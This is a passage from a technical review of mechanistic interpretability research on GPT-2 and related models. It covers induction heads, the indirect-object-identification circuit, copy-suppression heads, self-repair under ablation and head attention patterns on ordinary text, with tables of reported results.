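Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the reason. They used their own templates and added one or two sentences about Mary before the final clause. They first tested the original circuit on these prompts, then a version with added paths from the extra mentions of Mary.

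| Mentions of Mary | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain, as a side effect of the ablation. In the original circuit, the only path into the duplicate token and induction heads starts from the second "John", and the test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. The heads then have little chance to detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so the circuit avoids "John" every time. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking". Circuit tests in general can mislead in this way, because the ablation can raise a circuit's score by removing what makes the task difficult.

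In the whole model, the induction heads respond to both names. Heads 5.5 and 5.9 attended from the second occurrence of each name to the word after its first occurrence, about equally strongly for "John" and "Mary". Head 6.9's attention was clearly stronger for "John", and head 5.8's was stronger for "Mary". Adding paths from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads brought the circuit's performance closer to that of the whole model, which was weaker. For these prompts, heads 5.5 and 5.9 are therefore best described as detecting repeated names in general, not the subject specifically.

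Nainani and colleagues found that the circuits for the altered prompts contain the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 additional connections. They also suggest that head 3.0's behaviour carries over to the induction heads, which implies a link between the two kinds of head that Wang and colleagues did not find on ordinary IOI sentences.

The S-inhibition heads seem to partly explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attended mostly to the second "John" even when "Mary" was also repeated, while head 8.6 divided its attention about equally. Nainani and colleagues also point to previous-token head 2.2, which favours whichever name comes first. The model did better when Mary came first, so name order has some influence, but order alone does not identify who is giving the drink. Wang and colleagues had already said they did not understand the attention patterns of the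 S-inhibition heads.

An informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 is consistent with this. It put the extra "Mary" inside the name of a park, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". Over 128 matched pairs of sentences, the logit difference was only 0.23 lower on average than with a neutral park name, and accuracy stayed at about 95%. The duplicate token heads put more than half of their attention from the extra "Mary" on the first one. Most of the S-inhibition heads' attention still stayed on the second "John", so detecting a repeated name is evidently not enough to suppress it. The effect may be smaller than in the earlier tests because "Mary" is not the subject of a sentence here, but the experiment did not vary that, and it measured only attention and outputs, with no patching.

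### The same heads in another task

Induction heads would be of wider interest as repetition detectors if they did the same work outside IOI. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, 2023) compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. Each prompt contains one solved example, then a list of three objects (such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter) and a question about the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they traced both circuits in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers.

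Of the 32 heads among the most important 2% for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. The induction heads are part of this overlap. Merullo and colleagues give head 9.3 as an example, along with duplicate token head 6.4. Using repeated random tokens, they confirmed that the important heads at this stage include strong induction and duplicate token heads. The other seven heads act later in the process. IOI uses three inhibition heads and a negative head that do not help with Colored Objects, while Colored Objects uses three "content gatherer" heads to collect information about the question.

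If the question is about the pencil, the induction heads attend from the word "pencil" in the question to the token after its first mention. In this prompt that token is a comma, and copying it would not give the answer, "blue", which comes before the first "pencil". As in IOI, the position of the first mention is the useful information, but later heads use it in the opposite way. In IOI it steers the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects it helps steer them towards the colour of the repeated object.

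This is good evidence that the same heads contribute to both tasks, because path patching compared prompts that differed only in which object the question asked about. It is less clear that the heads send the same signal in both, because Merullo and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, did not separate position information from token information. The 78% figure also depends on the 2% cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure how similar two circuits are. In preliminary work, the circuits for tasks such as naming a country's capital had almost no overlap with the IOI circuit. In GPT-2 Large and XL, the heads that write most directly to the logits did not clearly overlap between the two tasks, though the test did not cover induction heads.

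GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly, mostly because it could not choose between the three listed colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The movers then gave the wrong colours less attention, as the IOI account predicts. The later part of the circuit, from inhibition heads to movers, therefore works on words other than names, even when the signal comes from an experimenter instead of the detection of a duplicate.

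### IOI in other models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) come closest to a replication across model sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, and found S-inhibition heads that rely on induction and duplicate token heads in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step of the circuit, they measured how much of the effect of removing everything upstream came from the heads they had identified. The shares were generally above 50% and stayed fairly stable over training, even as individual heads gained or lost roles.

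Tigges and colleagues also confirmed that positional information matters to the S-inhibition heads in Pythia. Removing it while keeping the token information lowered the logit difference and moved the name movers' attention from the indirect object to the subject. Their measure treats induction and duplicate token heads as one group, so for most of the models it cannot separate the two. The smallest, Pythia-160m, is more informative because its circuit has no duplicate token heads. There the induction heads appear to supply the signal without them. *Talking Heads* (2024) traced part of this route and found that Pythia-160m's induction head 4.11 feeds an inhibition head, 6.6, through its values. (It is unrelated to head 4.11 of GPT-2 small.)

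A more recent result appears to point the other way. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed heads with strong induction attention from three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. IOI accuracy changed very little:

| Model | Accuracy before | Change without induction-scoring heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −1 point |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −3 points |
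| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | −1 point |

In Pythia 1B, removing the previous-token heads instead lowered performance by 82 points, so the result can't be explained simply by these models being robust to losing heads.

Xu's accuracy figure counts how often the right name is the model's top prediction, so it can miss real effects. When Xu removed heads from OLMoE that attend to the subject, accuracy hardly changed, but the logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Removing the induction-scoring heads could have had a similar hidden effect. Duplicate token heads may also have supplied the signal after the induction heads were removed, which would reconcile Xu's result for Pythia 1B with the work on the Pythia family. Some caution about the numbers is warranted because Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of IOI prompts, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, which suggests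 a difference in the prompts or the measurement. The safest reading is that induction heads contribute to IOI in several models and that their importance varies.

Xu also found that head 12.8 of OLMo 1B and head 12.14 of OLMoE appear to have two roles. Both attend to the indirect object at END and belong to the induction-scoring group, like name movers 9.6 and 9.9 of GPT-2 small.

### A solution without induction heads

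A model can also solve a simple form of IOI without induction heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on sequences that consist of a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a closing marker. The model has to output the name that occurred once. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences.

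A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half, while a one-layer model with two heads reached perfect accuracy. In the two-head model, one head raises the scores of both names roughly equally, and the other raises the correct name's score and lowers the incorrect one's. Added together, their contributions roughly cancel for the incorrect name and reinforce each other for the correct one. The heads can't be performing induction, because that takes at least two layers and this model has only one.

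The toy task leaves out much of what makes IOI difficult. The names always appear in the same positions, and the model relies heavily on this. When Adhikari trained it without positional information, accuracy reached only about 70%. Every training batch also contained all 60 sequences, which left no new ones to test whether the model had learned a general rule. The experiment shows that finding the unrepeated name does not in principle require induction heads, but not that GPT-2 small could handle ordinary sentences without them.

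Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, which could in principle have formed an induction head. To see how the second layer used the first, he subtracted the first layer's output from each of the second head's inputs in turn. Removing it from the queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, from the values by 93%, and from the keys by 27%. Standard induction works through the keys, so this model seems to rely mainly on some other method.

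## Weight analysis: heads that suppress copying and their interaction with induction heads

The two negative heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general behavior, which they call copy suppression: when earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. They use "negative head" for any head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens.

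Induction heads predict tokens that appeared earlier in the context, which is the kind of prediction that copy-suppression heads reduce. A copy-suppression head is therefore likely to act wherever an induction head has made a strong prediction. This affects both the scores researchers use to find induction heads and the results they get by removing them.

### Copy suppression step by step

The phrase "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". In GPT-2 small, three things happen at the word "and":

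1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", copying it from two tokens back.
2. Head 10.7 reads that prediction in its query and attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war" and other words.

Head 10.7 improves the model's prediction when the copied token is wrong and worsens it when the token is right. In IOI, the name movers correctly predict "Mary", so the head pushes the model toward a mistake. McDougall and colleagues found that on web text the head worsens the prediction almost as often as it improves it, although its average effect is helpful. Most heads in the last three layers have a similar mix of effects.

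They studied the cases where the head helps most by replacing its output with an average and taking the 5% of predictions that worsened most. These cases account for half of the head's total benefit. They then read the model's intermediate predictions with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a given layer directly into logits, skipping the later layers. In 80% of the cases they sampled, the same token was among the model's ten strongest predictions just before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head suppresses another "Adobe", and the correct continuation is "passwords".

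### Evidence from the weights

Most of head 10.7's effect on prediction quality goes straight to the logits, so its own weights should show much of what it does. McDougall and colleagues computed two large tables from them, each with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

output table = W_U W_OV E

attention table = W_U W_QK E

The matrix W_U converts the residual stream into logits, and W_OV and W_QK are the head's two circuits. E holds the first MLP's output for each token on its own, which describes an input token in GPT-2 small better than the raw embedding does.

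Each column of the output table gives the change in every logit when the head attends only to one token. The diagonal entry is the change in that token's own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. For 98.86%, it is in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "this" and "the". Wang and colleagues had already found a similar pattern for names. The negative heads' reversed copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

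The result roughly holds on real text. When the head put more than 10% of its attention on an earlier token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

Each row of the attention table shows how strongly a query that contains the prediction of one token matches each token that might be in the text. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens, so a prediction of "love" matches an earlier "love" better than it matches any other token. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head might just match any vector with a similar one. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the prediction in the query with a representation of an input token, and the diagonal stood out much less. Head 10.7 therefore attends to earlier copies of the token that the model is about to predict. Duplicate token heads such as 3.0 show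 the reverse pattern and attend to earlier copies of the token that the model has just read.

Both tables describe idealised inputs, in which the query contains one prediction and the key contains one token. Real inputs contain more information, and some of it affects attention. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the real keys to E in the cases where the head was most useful, its attention to the main tokens typically fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

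### How much of the head's effect this explains

A table of weights cannot show how much of a head's behaviour on real text follows the pattern. For that, McDougall and colleagues designed a copy-suppression-preserving ablation, which deletes everything the head writes to the logits except copy suppression. It keeps output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point. From each of those, it keeps only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They compared this with removing the head's whole direct effect:

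effect explained = 1 − D(preserving ablation) / D(full ablation)

D is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predicted probabilities differ from the original ones. A perfect account of the head would give 100%.

| What the modified head keeps | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Output from strongly predicted tokens only | 95.2% |
| Suppression of the attended token only | 81.1% |
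| Both restrictions (copy suppression) | 76.9% |
| Attention recomputed from the predictions alone, output unrestricted | 25% |
| The same, with related tokens and fitted corrections for each token | 61% |

The first three rows support the account well. About 23% of the effect remains unexplained, and most of that loss comes from the restriction on output. The head also suppresses variants of a word, and the ablation discards that part of the output, which probably explains some of the loss. After attending to "prisons", for example, the head may suppress "prison" most. In 42% of the pairs on web text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not first, and in 90% of those cases the most suppressed token was a close variant of it, such as a plural or a capitalised form.

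The last two rows show a larger gap. The preserving ablation uses the head's real attention and only filters it. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention from the model's predictions, they recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after adding related words and fitting two numbers for every token. Something else in the query, which they could not identify, influences where the head attends. In 39 of the 57 cases (out of 6,000) where the improved version did worst, the head had attended most to a capitalised word. They interpret this as copy suppression that their method missed rather than a separate function, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

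The 76.9% figure also depends on how the effect is measured. Copy suppression recovers 82% of the head's net effect on prediction loss, but only 45% when gains and losses on individual tokens cannot cancel out. The same ablation recovers more than half of the effect of many other late heads, which do not suppress copying, though none scores as high as head 10.7. There is strong evidence that copy suppression is the head's main function, but weaker evidence about when the head performs it, and a minor second function has not been ruled out.

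### Why a suppressor can resemble an induction head

Suppose the text is the random string "fox lamp seven rope" followed by its copy. At the second "fox", an induction head attends to the first "lamp" and raises the logit for "lamp". If this head is in a layer before layer 10, the residual stream at layer 10 contains a prediction of "lamp", which has already occurred once in the text. Head 10.7 should then also attend to the first "lamp".

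| | Induction head | Copy-suppression head |
|---|---|---|
| Query contains | The current token, "fox" | The predicted token, "lamp" |
| Key contains | The token before "lamp" | "lamp" itself |
| Attends to | The first "lamp" | The first "lamp" |
| Effect on the logit of "lamp" | Raises it | Lowers it |

This step is an inference from the mechanism, because McDougall and colleagues report what head 10.7 writes on random tokens but not where it attends. They use the name "anti-induction heads" for the heads that Olsson and colleagues found with high induction scores and negative copying scores. For heads in several kinds of model, they compared negative copying on repeated random tokens with copy suppression on IOI sentences. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads that showed both behaviors, and head 10.7 of GPT-2 small ranked first on each.

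The comparison leaves out heads that showed only one of the two behaviours, and a correlation between outputs does not establish that the heads in other models use the same mechanism. Even so, a head that lowers the expected token in both random strings and sentences about Mary and John is more likely to follow one general rule than two separate ones, because the two kinds of text have little in common.

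The weights suggest that head 10.7 has a single function, though it would be labeled a negative name mover in a study of IOI and an anti-induction head in a study of random strings. A head that gets different labels on different tasks may therefore not be polysemantic.

If the inference about attention is right, a rule based on attention alone could count head 10.7 as an induction head too. A researcher who deletes heads by attention score may then remove copiers and suppressors together, and the effects of removing them would partly cancel in the output. The inference could easily be checked by removing the earlier induction heads and measuring whether head 10.7 still attends to "lamp".

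### Suppressors relax when copiers are gone

Suppression also changes the result when a researcher removes only the copiers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple illustration. One component adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the first component, the second has nothing to suppress. The logit then falls by only 0.3, although the first component had contributed 1. They define self-repair as the difference:

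self-repair = change in logit − change in the removed head's direct effect

Here the difference is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7. Ablation would make the copier look less than a third as important as its direct effect does.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair in IOI comes from suppressors. They ablated the name movers and recorded how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the total change. To check that the name movers caused the suppression, the researchers replaced the signal from the name movers to the negative heads with one from sentences containing unrelated names. The negative heads had attended much more to "Mary" than to the other name, but after the replacement the gap was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

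Wang and colleagues observed that head 10.7 contributes positively to the right answer once the name movers are removed. Weaker suppression alone could raise its contribution only to zero. The head may have started to suppress "John" instead, though nobody tested this in either paper.

Backup name movers repair the damage differently. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and when the name movers stop, they attend to it more and copy it themselves. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the backups along with the three name movers caused 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. They looked for backups by measuring how much the effect of ablating each head grew once the name movers were gone. This separated the known backups from other heads much better than the best method that used only the intact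 model (0.941 against 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

That method would probably miss suppressors. A head that suppresses copying less after the removal has a smaller effect, so its score would fall instead of rising. To find what hides an induction head's importance, researchers would need to look for both falling and rising scores.

Some self-repair happens without any response from other heads. Before computing logits, the model rescales the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they call the figure a rough guide because self-repair varies so much between tokens.

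### The missing measurement for induction heads

The 39% figure applies to name movers in IOI. Two of them, 9.6 and 9.9, also do well on the repeated-random-token test, but the experiment measured their effect while they copied a name from elsewhere in the sentence, not while they continued a repeated string.

The evidence on self-repair of induction heads doing induction is an aside. Rushing and Nanda write that "anecdotally" previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, perhaps because the model always needs them, but they give no figures. Their measure covers only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it would also be of little use for heads 5.5 and 6.9 in IOI, which act through other heads. On repeated text, where induction heads do write to the output, the copy-suppression account predicts at least some self-repair, which is in tension with the anecdote. Neither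 paper resolves this.

A small effect from removing one induction head does not by itself show self-repair. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a model that formed several induction heads. Accuracy was about 98% both with only the strongest head left and with only that head removed. The weaker heads' contributions add up, so together they are enough without the strongest one. They may already have been making these contributions before the removal, with no later component changing its output.

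The closest thing to a measurement of induction heads and suppressors together comes from the IOI circuit, where Wang and colleagues removed the negative heads with and without one of the fuzzy induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9:

| Removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| 10.7 and 11.10 | 4.07 |
| 10.7, 11.10 and 5.8 | 3.83 |
| 10.7, 11.10 and 5.9 | 3.33 |

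Removing both negative heads together helps more than the sum of the gains from removing each alone. The size of the difference is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give about 3.10 for the complete circuit in their main text but 2.62 in the table these figures come from. With a baseline of 3.10, the separate gains add up to 0.20 and the joint gain is 0.97. With a baseline of 2.62, they are 1.16 and 1.45. In both cases the heads partly compensate for each other, which fits the mechanism, since head 11.10 has less to suppress once head 10.7 has lowered a prediction. McDougall and colleagues found the same relation on web text, where up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on loss passed through head 11.10.

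With the negative heads gone, removing head 5.9 causes a loss of 0.74 and removing head 5.8 causes a loss of 0.24. These losses may be smaller when the negative heads are present, and suppression could explain why. Without head 5.9, the name movers would predict "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads would suppress that name less, offsetting part of the loss. But Wang and colleagues do not report the effect of removing 5.9 alone from the complete circuit, so the table cannot show how much the negative heads offset.

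### Whether suppression is already active before the ablation

The term "self-repair" suggests that later components respond to the damage from an ablation and compensate for it. Copy suppression suggests a less surprising explanation, that these components were already opposing a signal and the ablation removed it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by weakening a signal in steps instead of deleting it.

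They gave four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. For every statement they also had a version with the opposite truth value, so they could move such a neuron gradually from its normal value (a dose λ of 1) through the midpoint between the two versions (0) to its value on the opposite statement (−1). At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. The results were close to a straight line:

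contribution = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the component pushes against the signal when the signal is strong and pushes proportionally less as it weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. A component that switched on only after damage would instead give a flat line followed by a sudden rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three doses and used them to predict the contributions at doses in between. The predictions accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. That proportion is weak evidence about models in general, because they had chosen components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

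In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. This supports the idea that ablation releases existing opposition. It doesn't show that suppressors respond to induction heads in this way, because the experiment did not vary an induction head's prediction. The same design could test this by scaling down the induction heads' output on repeated text and checking whether head 10.7's suppression falls in proportion.

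### Other models and the order of training

There is less evidence for copy suppression outside GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, McDougall and colleagues' attention test identified two heads most clearly, both among the three most negative heads on IOI. They also found weaker examples in Pythia, but they do not have a detailed account of the mechanism in larger models. Ahmad and colleagues studied Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but the counterweights they found there are neurons and other single directions that affect a true-or-false verdict, not heads that suppress repeated tokens. These results leave open whether models released in 2025 and 2026 contain heads like 10.7.

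One theory is that copy-suppressing heads form to cancel a model's tendency to repeat the current token, a side effect of using the same matrix to read and predict tokens. Pythia has such heads even though it uses separate matrices, so this cannot be the whole explanation. A second theory is that they curb overconfidence. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, but that could be a by-product of some other function. Head 8.10, which the IOI circuit uses as an S-inhibition head, also noticeably reduces the model's confidence, so it may also have two roles. The third theory, which ties suppression most closely to induction, is that early components learn to copy too readily and later heads learn to correct them.

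If the third theory is right, copying should appear first in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that order in Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. For a period early in training, these models tend to predict the repeated name in IOI. At the low point, Pythia-160m predicted the right name only 31.7% of the time, and its logit difference was −0.753. A set of heads was already copying the repeated name, and replacing their output with averages raised the logit difference by 0.804. Head 8.9, which suppresses that name in the finished model, gave it less than 1% of its attention at that point and 85% a thousand training steps later.

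Dahiya and Blondin then put the final weights of head 8.9 into the early model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose to 0.849, about a third of the way to its final value. The copying heads were therefore lowering the logit difference before the model had learned to suppress copying.

Head 8.9 lowers the prediction of the wrong name, while GPT-2 small's head 10.7 lowers that of the right one, so the two are not direct counterparts. Copy suppression, by definition, also requires a head's attention to depend on the model's prediction, and Dahiya and Blondin do not show this for head 8.9. Nor do they show that the copying heads are induction heads. Their result fits the third theory but does not confirm it for heads like 10.7.

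Correcting earlier heads cannot be the only reason for suppression. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a much simpler model in which some heads attend to the same tokens as a copying head and suppress them, but work in parallel with it. They do not receive its output, so they cannot be correcting its mistakes. Suppression there seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's contribution.

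## Attention patterns on ordinary text

Ordinary text repeats only in places, but a head that scores as an induction head produces output at every token. The random-token test does not measure how much of that output comes from induction. To estimate this, some researchers replace a head's attention with a simple rule and measure how much worse the model predicts, while others look at where a head attends across a large sample of text.

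### How much of an induction head a simple rule recovers

Adam Scherlis used the first method in his replication note, printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His measure compares the model's loss, its average penalty for poor predictions, in three conditions:

share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the rule) / (loss without the head − normal loss)

In two-layer attention-only models, the idealised rule for an induction head recovered about 65% of the head's contribution by this measure, or about 75% with longer matches. For a previous-token head, the rule "attend to the previous token" recovered 99%. Since the method can account for almost all of a simple head's contribution, the shortfall for induction heads probably comes from the heads themselves.

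The missing 25% may come from loose matching rather than a second function. Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that match loosely over several preceding tokens, and the rule counts a loose match as no match. The other 75% may also include something other than induction. When there is nothing to match, the rule attends to the first token, and the head's output from there may act as a constant that the model's predictions rely on. The note does not name the text Scherlis used.

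In another note printed with the paper, Tom Lieberum describes giving GPT-2 XL a Harry Potter passage in which the first paragraph appears twice. At almost every token in the second copy, head 21.20 attended to the token that came after the same token in the first copy. Induction is therefore not confined to random strings, although ordinary text rarely repeats a whole paragraph.

Redwood Research's longer follow-up, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, used web text to study heads 1.5 and 1.6 of a two-layer attention-only model. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens where repetition generally predicts the next token better than fixed word-pair frequencies do. Feeding the two heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of this 0.053 increase they could undo with a given account of the heads' inputs.

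Causal scrubbing tests an account by replacing everything that shouldn't matter under that account with values from another text. If the account is right, the loss should hardly change. In the textbook account, an induction head's queries come only from the current token, its keys only from the previous-token head, and its values only from the attended token. The researchers tested these claims separately and then together.

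| Account of the inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adding the last three tokens to queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaving four first-layer heads untouched in queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| A more specific version of the row above | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

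In each row, the product of the three separate figures almost exactly matches the joint figure (for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36), so the errors in the three inputs seem to be roughly independent.

The 35% is compatible with Scherlis's 65% because the tests fix different things. Scherlis fixed where the head attends, while causal scrubbing restricts the information the head can use and lets it compute its own attention. A head could attend exactly as induction predicts and still do badly under causal scrubbing if it found the right token in a more complicated way. The 91% shows that the account includes nearly all the inputs that matter, but because the test left four heads untouched, it is only weak evidence of what the induction heads do with those inputs.

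Even in such a small model, the textbook description does not fully match how the heads behave. In "I've", the previous-token head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I", and at a full stop it often attends more than usual to the stop itself. Another first-layer head mostly attends to copies of the current token, but from "GOP" it also attends to "Democratic" and "Party". The researchers suspect that this helps the induction heads match related words.

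These figures come from tokens where induction is especially useful. The recovered share was lower when the researchers included every token, as one would expect if the heads also do something else. A footnote says that the heads probably do "some things in addition to induction", but the researchers did not try to identify those things.

### Head 1.4 and the docstring circuit

The most detailed single case is head 1.4 of a four-layer attention-only model trained on web text and Python code. Researchers found it while tracing how the model completes docstrings, the notes inside Python functions that describe each argument.

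Suppose a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and its docstring has a line for each one, starting with "param". After the line for "size", the next "param" should lead to "files". The model got about 75% of such cases right. The researchers then added more arguments so that it could not succeed by counting lines or by ruling out names it had already used. Accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing. On these harder prompts, they found the following steps:

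1. In the function's definition, head 1.4 attends from the comma after "size" back to "size" and writes information about it at the comma. Head 2.0 then carries this information to "files".
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 attends from the latest "param" to "size", the token after the previous "param".
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the two pieces of information about "size" to find "files" in the definition, and copy it to the output.

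In the first step, head 1.4 acts as a fuzzy previous-token head, attending to the last few tokens instead of just one. In the second, it attends like an induction head. Removing it everywhere would damage both steps, and a researcher who knew it only as an induction head might attribute all the damage to induction. Copying "size" to the output in the second step would be a mistake. Later heads instead use "size" to find the right place in the definition, much as later heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit use the output of heads 5.5 and 6.9.

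This account of the circuit is incomplete. With only eight heads intact, the model got 42% of the harder prompts right. Adding three more raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model's 56%. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%. Some heads outside the circuit therefore lower the model's accuracy.

To find out what determines head 1.4's role, the researchers gave the model short prompts with one token, three different words and then the first token again. When the repeated token was "param", the head attended to the word after its first occurrence. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon" or "oil", it attended only to the start of the text, which the researchers took to mean that it was inactive. The head's role also depended on the surrounding text, since putting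 an equals sign just before the last comma restored the induction pattern.

The "lemon" result makes it doubtful that head 1.4 would pass the random-token test. A random string contains mostly tokens like "lemon", so the head could get a low induction score even though it performs induction on code. The researchers did not report a score. Head 1.4 is therefore good evidence that one head can combine induction with other work, but weaker evidence about heads selected by their induction scores.

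### Five million rows of attention

The docstring prompts were still a narrow sample, so in 2023 researchers looked at head 1.4 on text from the model's training data. They drew 5,000 prompts at random, which gave about 5 million rows of attention. Each row records how the head, at one position, divides its attention among the tokens up to that point. They labelled a row with a simple behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it, and "unknown" otherwise.

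The most common label for head 1.4 was attention to a few previous tokens. The second was inactivity, meaning that the head attends to the markers at the start and end of a text, and the third was "unknown". The published breakdown lists induction only in a mixture with attention to previous tokens. On this evidence, induction accounts for a small part of the head's attention.

Rows that the method left unclassified, or "unknown", can still follow a pattern. For two tokens that consist of a line break and some indentation, about 87% of the rows were unknown, but in many of them the head attended from the line break to an earlier one with more indentation. The researchers believe that this pattern accounts for most of the unknown rows at those two tokens, but they did not count how many rows showed it. In another unknown row, the head attended from "width" to recent tokens that seemed to stand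 for arithmetic operations.

A 95% rule is strict. If the head gives 90% of its attention to the token that induction predicts and 10% to the start of the text, and no label covers that mixture, the row counts as unknown. The rule keeps the labels reliable, but it makes the labelled shares closer to minimums than to estimates. The method also weights all rows equally, although the head's attention may matter much more for some predictions than for others.

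### Removing one role at a time

To test whether the patterns matter, the researchers built a set of prompts for each of three behaviours. They made head 1.4 attend only to the start of the text at one position at a time and left it unchanged at the others. For each behaviour, the table gives the results at the position where the head shows it.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Mean probability of correct token, before and after |
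|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Without the previous-token behaviour, the probability of the correct token falls by more than half, but that token usually remains the model's top prediction, so accuracy alone understates the effect.

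Head 1.4 does different things at different positions of the same text, so ablating one position at a time separates its roles, while deleting the whole head would remove them all together. On the induction prompts, probability fell by about 20 percentage points when the ablation was at the position where the head performs induction, and by less than 5 at any other position. In the other two sets, the losses elsewhere were negligible. The ablation replaces the head's usual attention with attention to the start of the text, which also seems to be what the head does when idle, so the result is closer to what the model normally receives than an output of zeros would be.

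The method still removes everything the head does at the chosen position. If the head divides its attention there between an induction target and the last few tokens, as many rows in the survey suggest, the test does not show which part mattered. It also provides little evidence about copying, because the induction prompts specify the attended token and the correct answer together, as one of three pairs. The test therefore measures where the head attends, not whether it promotes the token it finds there.

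The handwritten prompts have further limits. The researchers designed them to resemble Python code and to produce behaviour they had already seen. The 120 induction prompts use only three pairs of tokens, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Ablation results on these prompts show that each behaviour can matter a lot, but not how often such situations arise or how much each behaviour adds to the head's total contribution.

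A researcher could combine the two halves of the study by classifying the rows on natural text, ablating the head at each of those positions, and adding up the change in loss for each class. The totals would give an estimate of how much of the head's useful work is induction. They would not explain how the head switches between roles, a question on which the researchers say they made no meaningful progress.

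### A rhyme head and a line-width head

Luger and colleagues use their HeadVis tool to inspect a much larger model, Claude Haiku 3.5, in this way. As in the 2023 study, they look at attention across a broad sample of text.

In one poem, a rhyme-matching head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It also performs ordinary induction in the same poem, attending from the end of "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". The head matches rhyming words in the first case and identical text in the second, but in both it copies the token it attends to. Other heads match the first item of one list with the first item of another.

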